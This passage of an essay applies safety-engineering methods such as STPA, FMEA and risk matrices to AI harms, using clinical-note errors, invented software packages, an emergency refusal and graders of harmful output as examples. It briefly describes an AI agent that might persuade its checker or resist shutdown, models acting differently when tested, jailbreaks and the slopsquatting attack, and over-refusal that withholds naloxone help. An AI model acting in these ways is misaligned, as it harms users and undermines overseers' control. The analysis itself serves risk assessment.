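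Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company. The possible causes of harm included a software bug, but many were human or organisational. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers objected. The agent might persuade the person checking its work. Nobody had a way to confirm that a reset of the agent's memory had worked.

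It's hard to tell how much of this is due to STPA, because the original sketch did not aim to be exhaustive and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. There is some evidence for STPA from elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who used it on a prescription-monitoring system and found previously unrecognised hazards. Mylius also cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents, though that count relies on a judgement made with hindsight.

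### OpenAI's 2022 analysis of Codex

Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI tried hazard analysis on Codex, a language model that wrote programs from plain-English descriptions. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) found the usual severity categories too narrow for language models, so they wrote new ones.

| Severity | Definition, abridged |
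|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, loss of a system or irreversible environmental damage |
| 2. Critical | Harm that may put several people in hospital, including through manipulation or discrimination, or serious errors affecting many people |
| 3. Major | Injury or serious error affecting a few people |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

They rated likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and each combination of severity and likelihood led to a decision. A hazard rated 2B was unacceptable and meant stopping to fix the problem, one rated 2C went to senior management, and one rated 1E was acceptable after a management review.

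Engineers normally know what a system can do before they assess its risks. Nobody knew this for Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and it could not design software that spanned several modules.

These results informed the likelihood ratings. In an illustrative table, the hazard of states or other groups using Codex to build weapons systems was rated 1E, because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. Its tendency to complete buggy code with more bugs was rated 2B, and controls such as security scanning improved that rating only to 2C.

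Converting test results into a likelihood letter took judgement, and Khlaaf and colleagues say that quantitative data were not always obtainable. The rating for weapons changes from 1E to 3E after limits on usage and on the generation of helper functions, which lowers the severity but not the likelihood. It's hard to see how a usage limit would make a finished weapon less deadly. The "improbable" rating also depended on a model weakness that Khlaaf and colleagues expected to shrink, so they proposed continuous re-testing. Models now write programs that span many modules, so an analyst could not reuse that rating.

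### Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods

Less than a year later, Khlaaf, who led the Codex analysis, criticised how AI researchers were borrowing from safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that fault trees and FMEA are unsuitable for AI because they were developed for hardware that fails at random. For example, a valve sticks now and then, engineers can measure how often, and a spare helps because two valves rarely stick at once. Software fails systematically, meaning that a fault has a definite cause and persists until somebody changes the design.

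Machine learning adds a further difficulty, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Another problem is that FMEA examines individual parts, while many harms come from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf recommends system-level methods, including STPA, and a written definition of where and how the system will operate. She also considers the 2022 framework's list of hazard sources, which includes "application" and "regulatory and legal oversight", too general to help an analyst identify particular hazards.

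Bloomfield and Rushby share the concern about whole systems but still see a reason to study components, because current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure. McDermid and colleagues think the older methods can be adapted, as HAZOP already has been for software and for perception in self-driving vehicles. For general-purpose models, they suggest starting from broad "deviation classes", such as a model encountering conditions unlike its training data. An analyst would then turn each class into a concrete question, such as whether French and German road signs differ in ways that could cause errors in a self-driving car. They describe the idea as speculative.

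Khlaaf's objection matters most for the probabilities in an FMEA. An invented allergy misleads the next prescriber whether or not the failure that produced it was random, but a systematic failure has no fixed rate. Suppose the assistant records a relative's allergy as the patient's whenever a patient mentions one. If that happens in one consultation per thousand at one clinic and one in fifty at a family clinic, the same model has a failure rate of 0.1% at the first and 2% at the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept statistical testing for claims that need only modest confidence, provided that assumptions such as those about the environment hold. They add that typical AI benchmarks don't meet that standard.

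Khlaaf accepts FMEA as one part of a wider assessment, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. An FMEA table is a reasonable way to organise the consequences of a language model's failures, but it is a poor source of probabilities.

### An invented drug in a clinical note

OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, can add phrases that nobody spoke. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs in medical records. A related error would be assigning a drug to the wrong person. For example, a woman might mention that her husband takes gliclazide, a tablet that lowers blood sugar, and an AI assistant could add it to her list of medicines.

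| Step | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|
| The assistant puts gliclazide in the draft note | Software that prints the patient's supporting words beside each drug |
| The doctor signs the note | The doctor, by reading the list |
| The drug enters her record | Software that flags a drug nobody has prescribed, or the patient on reading her copy |
| A hospital admits her months later, and a ward doctor copies the list | A pharmacist who compares it with what her pharmacy has dispensed |
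| A nurse brings her the tablet | The patient, by explaining that she doesn't take it |
| Her blood sugar falls dangerously low | A nurse who notices and gives her glucose |

These barriers are weaker than they look. Printing the supporting words works well against pure inventions, but it is less help here because the patient did say "gliclazide". The ward doctor sees a signed record and may assume that somebody has already checked it. If the woman arrives at the hospital confused by an infection, she may not object to the tablet, and the nurse may mistake the first signs of low blood sugar for signs of the infection. The infection would then be a common cause that weakened both of the last two barriers.

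### An invented software package

Programmers usually use some ready-made packages, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and publish malicious code under it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes this attack, known as slopsquatting, in six stages.

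| Stage | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|
| The attacker questions models and collects invented names | Very little, since a large search costs only about $1,160 |
| The attacker registers a malicious package under one of the names | The registry, by prohibiting the name |
| A developer asks a model for code | Nothing, since the request is legitimate |
| The model recommends the invented name | Software that checks names as the model writes |
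| The developer's package manager installs the package | The developer, or a company list of approved packages |
| The malicious code runs | An isolated machine with no passwords or customer data on it |

Churilov gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues' earlier study of 2024's models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The open-source model in Churilov's study, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. Its rate of 4.8% was the second highest of the five.

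Weaker models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Letting the models retrieve information before answering reduced this to 11.5%. The rates also depend on what counts as an invented package. Including Python's built-in modules would have raised the 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after he checked the names against the live registries and stopped counting some correct references to real packages as errors.

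An invented package name can lead to harm only if an attacker registers it. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. If models invent 4% of the packages they name and about 1% of invented names are registered within six months, roughly 4 in 10,000 recommendations point to a name registered in that time. If only the one confirmed package was malicious, about 2 in 100,000 recommendations point to malware.

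These estimates are crude because they treat all invented names as equally common, whereas an attacker would choose the most common ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one successful registration could reach users of every model. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. The estimates do not cover installation, which Churilov did not measure.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, with no visible increase in registrations. This is only mildly reassuring, since the study was too small to detect anything less than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

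The most obvious barrier is to check that a package exists. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names as the model writes. But any check against a registry's current list fails once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run locally, and a classifier flagged 179 of their 823 package recommendations as invented. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, many as lookalikes of better-known packages. Not all of these existing packages were malicious, because the classifier relied on suspicious-looking package details and also flagged a Mozilla project.

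An AI agent with permission to install packages can install one without the developer checking it first. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers have used names invented by AI to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

### A refusal in an emergency

A man finds his friend unconscious from an opioid overdose. There is a naloxone spray in the house that could reverse the overdose, but he has never used one. He asks a chatbot how to use it, and the chatbot declines to answer because the question involves illegal drugs.

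1. The friend is already in danger before the chatbot is involved. Somebody else in the house could recognise the overdose and act.
2. The man asks the chatbot before calling an ambulance. The app could display the emergency number as soon as he describes the situation.
3. The chatbot refuses. It could still tell him to call for help immediately, and a better-trained model would explain how to use the spray.
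4. He rephrases the question, searches the web or gives up. The leaflet in the box could give him the instructions, as could an emergency call handler.
5. His friend goes without enough oxygen for several minutes. An ambulance crew could still save him if somebody has called one.

The harm caused by the refusal is the difference between this outcome and the outcome if the model had answered. A blunt refusal might even help if it made the man ring for an ambulance two minutes sooner. A benchmark's refusal rate therefore can't show whether refusals make people safer. A fault tree that starts from an untreated overdose would include the refusal alongside other causes of delay, such as fear of the police. The Codex analysis covered this kind of harm by counting "denial of consequential services" as a direct harm.

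Refusals can also make a model look better on other measures. In Churilov's study, 5.0% of the packages GPT-5.4-mini named were invented, the highest share of any model tested. Yet it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

### Help with an attack

If somebody instead asks a model how to release a poisonous gas in a railway station and the model complies, several more things have to happen before anyone is hurt.

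The person asking must intend harm, and most people who type such questions are probably curious, testing the model or writing fiction. The developer can stop the pathway to harm by training the model to refuse and filtering its answers. Tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past those safeguards, mostly measure this step. McDermid and colleagues observe that jailbreaks succeed in tens of percent of attempts in some evaluations, whereas safety engineers might aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations. They add that whether that rate is acceptable for jailbreaks depends on the context of use.

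The answer must also be correct. Confabulation is therefore a barrier to harm, although a wrong recipe might still injure the person who tries it or their neighbours. The Codex team's weapons rating relied on the model's inability to give a working answer. This barrier weakens as models improve, even if the safeguards don't change. Training the clinical assistant to invent less could also make its dangerous answers more reliable.

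A correct answer is useful only to someone with the materials, equipment and skill to follow it. Suppliers can refuse to sell the ingredients, and a beginner may fail because of a practical difficulty that the instructions don't mention. The person then has to go through with the plan, which gives relatives and the police a chance to intervene. Finally, the gas has to reach people before station staff can evacuate them. If the same instructions were already easy to find and follow, the model might have added little to the risk at any of these steps.

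The correctness of the model's answer matters for requests like this one, but not for all wrongful compliance. For example, a record of a medical examination that never took place is dangerous because it is false.

### Pathways that nobody has listed

No method can prove that a list of pathways is complete, but an analyst can show that it isn't by repeating the analysis from a different starting point and finding a pathway the list lacks. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes an attack that resembles slopsquatting, except that the model doesn't invent the package name. Researchers registered a name that documentation already pointed to, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent then contacted their server. An FMEA that began with confabulation would miss this pathway, but a fault tree that began with "the agent installs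 a stranger's code" could reveal both it and slopsquatting.

Two teams working separately can also estimate how much they have missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 pathways, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's pathways. If it has found the same share of all pathways, the total is:

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams have found 25 pathways, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because a pathway that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other too.

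The estimate would be even worse if both teams relied on the same AI model. Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of the work of hazard analysis, which would make it cheaper to repeat. But these tools bring their own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found that a tampered system description could steer the analysis, and that a tool could send out its report with unresolved errors.

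Khlaaf proposes avoiding gaps by working through fixed categories, including the application, the users, the points of attack, people's protected characteristics and the organisation's assets. The analyst has to consider every category, even those that don't look risky. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent darker skin. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering how a poor or malicious human might behave in a similar setting. They think this would have warned Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations and that hostile users taught to make racist statements within a day.

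When a safety case already exists, Mylius recommends checking it against the scenarios from an STPA. Any scenario that no claim addresses is a gap. The maker of the note-writing assistant could also leave room for gaps that nobody has found. The earlier argument divided the whole allowance of ten injuries per 100,000 notes among known failure modes. Reserving two of the ten for unknown ones would be more cautious, but the right reserve is hard to choose because even if only five of thirty pathways are missing, they could include the most dangerous one.

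## Grading failures by their consequences

After listing the harm pathways, an analyst still has to decide which failures deserve the most attention. This requires severity weights like those in the earlier arithmetic, which the analyst has to set by grading each failure on the harm it could lead to.

### Errors in 450 clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded clinical notes this way. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary care appointments. In most of the experiments, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote a note from each transcript, and the researchers varied its instructions or the steps it followed.

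Two doctors checked every note against its transcript. They counted a sentence in the note as a confabulation if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Confabulations | Omissions |
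|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Error rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The average note had nine times as many omissions as confabulations, although the omission rate was only a little over twice the confabulation rate. The omission rate is per transcript sentence and the confabulation rate is per note sentence, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

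Asgari and colleagues conclude that confabulations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, since a confabulation was much more likely to be major. But there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major confabulations, and a hospital has to deal with all the errors in its notes.

A severity-weighted count combines the two grades. If a minor error scores 1 point and a major error scores $w$ points, the totals are:

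$$\text{confabulations} = 107 + 84w \qquad \text{omissions} = 1426 + 286w$$

With $w = 10$, confabulations score 947 and omissions 4,286. A larger $w$ lowers the ratio of omissions to confabulations towards 3.4, but omissions still score higher however large $w$ is. The order could reverse only if a major confabulation did at least 3.4 times as much harm as a major omission. That is possible, because "major" covers everything from an unnecessary blood test to a death.

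Some confabulations may well be that dangerous. Of the 191, 82 were pure fabrications and 56 were negations, in which the note contradicted something clinically relevant. The rest mixed up topics or invented a cause for a condition. Asgari and colleagues worry most about negations, which appeared mainly in the plan for the patient's care. Another clinician may act on the plan without having heard the consultation, and so can't tell which version is true.

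About 35% of the major omissions concerned the patient's history, a category that includes medicines and allergies. These roughly 100 errors outnumbered all the major confabulations.

Grading an error "major" also means assuming that nobody corrects the note, which sets $m$, the share of errors that doctors miss in the earlier chain, to 100%. The grade requires only that harm could follow. The 0.19 and 0.64 are therefore counts of potentially dangerous errors in drafts, and they don't show how many of those errors doctors catch. Doctors may be less likely to catch omissions than other errors because there is nothing on the page to notice.

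### How much the instructions mattered

The totals conceal large differences between experiments, each of which covered 25 notes.

| Experiment | What GPT-4 did | Major confabulations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Followed a structured template | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | Extracted a list of facts, then wrote the note | 25 | 47 |
| 8 | Followed a template with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 |
| 11 | Filled in a fixed form for electronic records | 2 | 0 |

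Experiment 5 accounts for 25 of the 84 major confabulations, even though it extracted the facts first. Two other experiments used notes that clinicians had written and notes with deliberate flaws. The 1.47% rate pools these different experiments, so it is not the error rate of any product.

Experiment 8 had one fewer major confabulation than experiment 11 but ten more major omissions, so it is the better design only if a major confabulation is more than ten times as bad as a major omission. Both results may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers refined their instructions on the same consultations they used to measure the improvement.

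Asgari and colleagues describe their best error rates as lower than human ones, citing a study by Moramarco and colleagues that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But they compare the model's major errors with human errors of every severity. If all omissions are counted, experiments 8 and 11 had 3.4 and 2.2 per note, still below four but by a much smaller margin.

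Their own test with clinicians was less favourable to the model. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more confabulations than the model's but fewer omissions, and omissions accounted for most major errors.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first set of instructions. Volunteer doctors did the initial labelling, but two of the authors reviewed all the labels and scored the clinical impact of the errors. A safety case that relied on these grades would need someone outside the company to repeat the scoring.

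Comparisons of several commercial products are less encouraging. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians, using recordings of standardised patient visits. The AI notes scored lower in all ten areas of quality, according to RT's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes*. A lower quality score doesn't necessarily mean a note is less safe, though, because a badly organised note loses marks even if it endangers nobody.

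A 2025 study in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health* tested five commercial scribes on 14 simulated consultations. Praxis EMR's *Ambient AI in Medicine*, a blog post from a software vendor, gives the error rate as 26.3%. This is 18 times the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found, but an error rate depends heavily on what researchers divide by. The 191 confabulations that Asgari and colleagues counted are 1.47% of sentences or 42 per 100 notes, and neither figure measures how many could injure a patient.

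### The NHS harm scale and the hazard log

Two grades are too few for a safety case, since "major" covers both a delayed appointment for one patient and the deaths of several. The clinical safety case report in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses five levels, which depend on both the injury and the number of patients. Asgari and colleagues adopted the same scale.

| Level | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
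|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | | Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
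| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, or minor upset |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or minor upset | |

If the patient with the false penicillin allergy spends a week in intensive care and recovers, the harm is considerable, and if the patient dies, it is major. When several patients suffer the same injury, the harm moves up one level, and the increase is the same for two patients as for two thousand.

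The analyst then combines the level of harm with a likelihood in a risk matrix.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk that scores 1 needs no further action, and one that scores 2 is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth. A score of 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable.

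These scores go into a hazard log, a table that lists each hazard with its risk rating and the controls meant to reduce it. DCB0129 requires software makers to manage clinical risk, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the software.

Makers fill in the log differently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 Standards Part 6* (2025), from a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject, reports wide variation in how people interpret the headings "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". For a note-writing assistant, one maker might count the doctor's review as an existing control and include its effect in the initial risk rating. Another might rate the unreviewed draft first and credit the review later. The first maker's initial rating would then be close to the second maker's final rating,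 and a hospital comparing the two logs could easily pick the wrong product.

The standards are also older than the products, as the active version of DCB0129 is still NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address AI or ambient voice technologies. Its consultation on changes closed on 11 September 2026. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, but NHS England expects future versions to use newer powers that can compel compliance. Participants in its 11 focus groups widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products, which would make grading harm even more important.

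### What a risk matrix hides

The likelihood words in the matrix have no unit. "Very high" means certain or almost certain, but that could be per note, per patient or per year. In the hypothetical hospital group, the assistant invents one allergy per thousand notes, which leads to an expected 1.2 injuries a year from 100,000 notes, each assumed to be considerable.

| What the analyst rates | Chance | Likelihood | Score |
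|---|---|---|---|
| An injury from any one note | About 1 in 83,000 | Very low | 2 |
| At least one injury in a year | About 70% | High | 3 |
| At least one invented allergy in a year | Almost certain | Very high | 4 |

The analyst's choice of row determines whether the failure is rated tolerable, undesirable or unacceptable. The last row also pairs the likelihood of an error with the severity of an injury, as if every error led to one. Asgari and colleagues similarly combine how often an error appears in the text with the harm that could follow. This rating leaves out the doctor's review and everything after it.

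The likelihood words correspond to percentage ranges. Below 1% is very low, 10% to 60% is medium, and above 90% is very high. But a wide range can include very different rates. If an analyst applied the same cut-offs to harm, an error that killed one patient per 200 notes would have a very low likelihood and a major consequence. It would score 2, although it would kill 500 of the hospital group's patients a year. Rating the consequence as catastrophic, because several patients would die, would raise the score only to 3.

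An analyst can also lower a score without making patients any safer, by dividing a hazard in two. Suppose that 12% of notes lead to considerable harm through a wrong allergy list, which makes the likelihood medium and the score 3. If the analyst logs invented and missing allergies separately, at 6% each, both likelihoods are low and both scores are 2.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands defined with numbers and units, such as a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, which would prevent some of the confusion. A matrix is reasonable for deciding which hazards a team should discuss first. It can't show whether a system meets a limit of ten injuries per 100,000 notes, because adding up the scores in a hazard log doesn't give a number of injuries.

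### Grading answers and refusals

A general chatbot is harder to grade than a clinical assistant, because graders seldom know who is asking or what that person will do with the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models mostly either complied fully or refused. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, and penalized more severe violations more heavily.

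OpenAI also used a reasoning model to grade how harmful the unsafe responses were.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst outcome is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst outcome is moderate, and harm is unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst outcome is moderate, with a non-trivial likelihood |
| High | The worst outcome is severe, or moderate or severe harm is likely |

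On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Because these are shares of unsafe responses, they don't show how often either model gave a dangerous answer, and a model could lower its share just by producing more trivial violations. But GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so its rate of moderately or highly harmful answers per prompt was at least about two-thirds lower than o3's.

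Grading failures by severity can change the assessment of a model. In a more controlled comparison between two otherwise similar models, the one with the new training did slightly worse on malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe, which a count of failures alone would not show.

The summary of the four grades doesn't make clear how to grade an answer that has a tiny chance of helping someone kill thousands. Such an answer fits "negligible" because harm is extremely unlikely, but it also fits "high" because the worst outcome is severe. Most catastrophic risks are like this, so a frontier safety case would need separate figures for likelihood and severity.

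OpenAI measured helpfulness on a different scale, from 1 to 4, on which a flat refusal scores 1, so a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of quality rather than a possible cause of harm. On these scales, the earlier refusal to explain a naloxone spray could count as safe but unhelpful. An analyst adding it to a severity-weighted count could tell little about its severity from the wording, because the harm depends on what happens next.

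Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft graded prompts as well as responses in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, self-harm, hate and violence, and sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. People then rated the harm in each prompt and response from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%.

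The 36% figure sounds worse than it is, because most of the pairs with equal severity were safe prompts with safe answers. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 received a milder response, 83 an equally severe one and 8 a more severe one. Another 32 safe prompts received harmful responses, 29 of them at the lowest harmful grade.

The scale also measures how explicit a text is, which can differ from how much harm it does. One user described an interest in bondage, and the model replied with detailed safety advice, such as choosing handcuffs with a quick-release lever. Annotators gave the reply the highest grade for sexual content because of its detail, though a person who followed the advice would probably be less likely to get hurt. In another example, they graded a one-sentence remark about thumbscrews as safe for violence and the reply, a historical explanation of how thumbscrews worked, as medium.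 Content grades are useful for a filter, but a safety case would need an argument that links explicit text to injury.

### The same advice for different people

Severity depends on the person affected as well as on the error. Leaving a blood-thinning drug out of a note may be harmless for a patient who only needs a repeat prescription for hay fever but fatal for one about to have surgery.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for health and financial advice. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that almost anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients at three levels of vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. A grading model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each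 answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one.

Without a profile, the typical answer scored 5 (safe). For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe). Scores for the least vulnerable users stayed level or rose, so the grader was not simply harsher whenever it was given a profile.

Users often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five such facts to each question. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to nearly 4, but remained about a point below the scores the grader gave without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant and the facts that users said they would disclose had similar effects, because the two lists were nearly the same.

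Kempermann and colleagues did not check the grader against experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is believable, but the gap is awkward to record in a hazard log, which usually gives each hazard one severity. The maker of the assistant could rate each hazard for the worst credible patient, which is cautious but makes nearly every hazard major. It could instead estimate how many patients of each kind the clinics see and give each group its own severity, but that requires data from the hospital.

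### Who grades, and how well graders agree

Using a model as the grader is cheap, but it can miss many of the harmful responses it is meant to find. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade their 1,250 responses in each of the four categories, which made 5,000 decisions. People had marked 146 of these as harmful. GPT-5 found 70 of them and wrongly flagged 233 others. Its accuracy was still 93.4% because nearly all the responses were safe, and a grader that marked everything safe would have reached 97.1%.

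GPT-5 was much better at grading prompts than responses, finding 92% of the harmful prompts. Responses were longer and often mentioned harmful things to explain or warn about them. DeepSeek V3.1 missed even more of the harmful responses, about two-thirds. These results don't show that OpenAI's or Kempermann's graders were equally poor, since the instructions and material differed, but a safety case that relies on model grades should include a similar comparison with human grades.

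OpenAI had three to five human reviewers compare responses to each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without showing them the company's content policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found half as many clearly unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking. The reviewers had a good record on professional tasks but were not necessarily experts in weapons or hacking, and a non-expert can't easily tell whether a technical answer would work.

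Experts also disagree with each other. The main text of the paper by Asgari and colleagues does not report how often the two doctors agreed before the senior clinician decided. Even a simple percentage would have been hard to interpret, because graders sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two doctors each randomly labelled 44% of confabulations as major, they would agree on 51% of cases. If two doctors who judged each case also labelled 44% as major and agreed on 75% of cases, kappa would be 0.49, only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

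Disagreement about the line between minor and major errors matters much more for omissions than for confabulations. If a stricter group of doctors reclassified one in ten minor errors as major, major confabulations would rise from 84 to about 95, an increase of 13%. Major omissions would rise from 286 to about 429, an increase of 50%, because there were so many minor omissions to reclassify. The rate of major omissions would rise from 0.64 to 0.95 per note.

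## Estimating how often a failure will occur in use

The chain from model failure to harm begins with $f$, the failure rate per use. A developer can measure a failure rate on a test before release, but a safety case needs the rate in real consultations or conversations, which can be very different. Test writers often choose hard cases, and a few hundred prompts will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

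### Reweighting a test by real use

If a test has the wrong mix of cases, the analyst can correct the result with the operational profile, the mix that the system meets in real use. The analyst sorts uses into groups, measures the failure rate $f_k$ in each group, and weights it by that group's share of real use, $w_k$:

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Suppose the maker of the note-writing assistant tests it on 10,000 notes, mostly from consultations with one patient and no visitors. The hospital group's appointment records show a different mix of consultations.

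| Consultation | Share of test notes | Share of real notes | Invented allergies per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient alone | 80% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Relative present | 15% | 35% | 2 |
| Interpreter present | 5% | 15% | 6 |
| **Average with test shares** | | | **1.0** |
| **Average with real shares** | | | **1.85** |

The earlier safety case allowed at most one invented allergy per 1,000 notes. The assistant meets that limit on the mix of notes used in testing but exceeds it by a wide margin on the mix found in real use. If doctors miss 70% of the invented allergies and one in 40 of those missed leads to an injury, 100,000 notes would result in 3.2 injuries, more than the two allowed.

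The new estimate is also less certain than the old one, because only 500 of the test notes involved an interpreter and only three of those contained an invented allergy. These three errors account for almost half of the 1.85, and one more would have raised it to 2.15. The maker would do better to make interpreted consultations a much larger share of the test than they are of real use, and then weight the results to match real use.

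Reweighting corrects only for recorded differences between the test and actual use. If the interpreters in the test spoke slowly and clearly, the estimate of 6 per 1,000 is too low for a busy clinic. Reweighting also can't account for a group that nobody tested, because there is no failure rate to weight.

For a general-purpose model, even listing the groups is hard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and note that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

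An agent's profile should also include how long its tasks last. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents, and concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the distribution and length of tasks in real deployment. It then built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen. Those tests are useful for checking whether a fix works, but situations that cause failures are far more common in them than in ordinary use, so the failure rate on them is not an estimate of $f$.

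### What a clean test can show

Suppose reviewers check $n$ notes and find no invented allergies. If the true rate is $p$ and the notes are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean notes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
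|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Asgari and colleagues used 25 notes per experiment. In their best result, none of the notes had a major omission, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one note in nine. That rate is a pessimistic upper bound, not a best guess. A common way to get a best guess is to add half a failure to the count and one to the number of trials, which gives 1.9% for 25 notes with no major omissions.

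If reviewers find one failure, the maker needs 473 notes instead of 299 to support the same 1% bound. It can't fix the fault and count a rerun of the original 299 notes as a clean test, because it has now adjusted the product to fit those notes. The bound also depends on how many failures reviewers catch. If they notice only half of all invented allergies, 299 apparently clean notes support a bound of about 2% rather than 1%.

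The formula also fails when the notes resemble each other. Suppose the maker produces 300 test notes from 30 recorded consultations by rewording each one ten times. If the assistant copes with one version of a consultation, it will probably cope with the other nine, so they add little information. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

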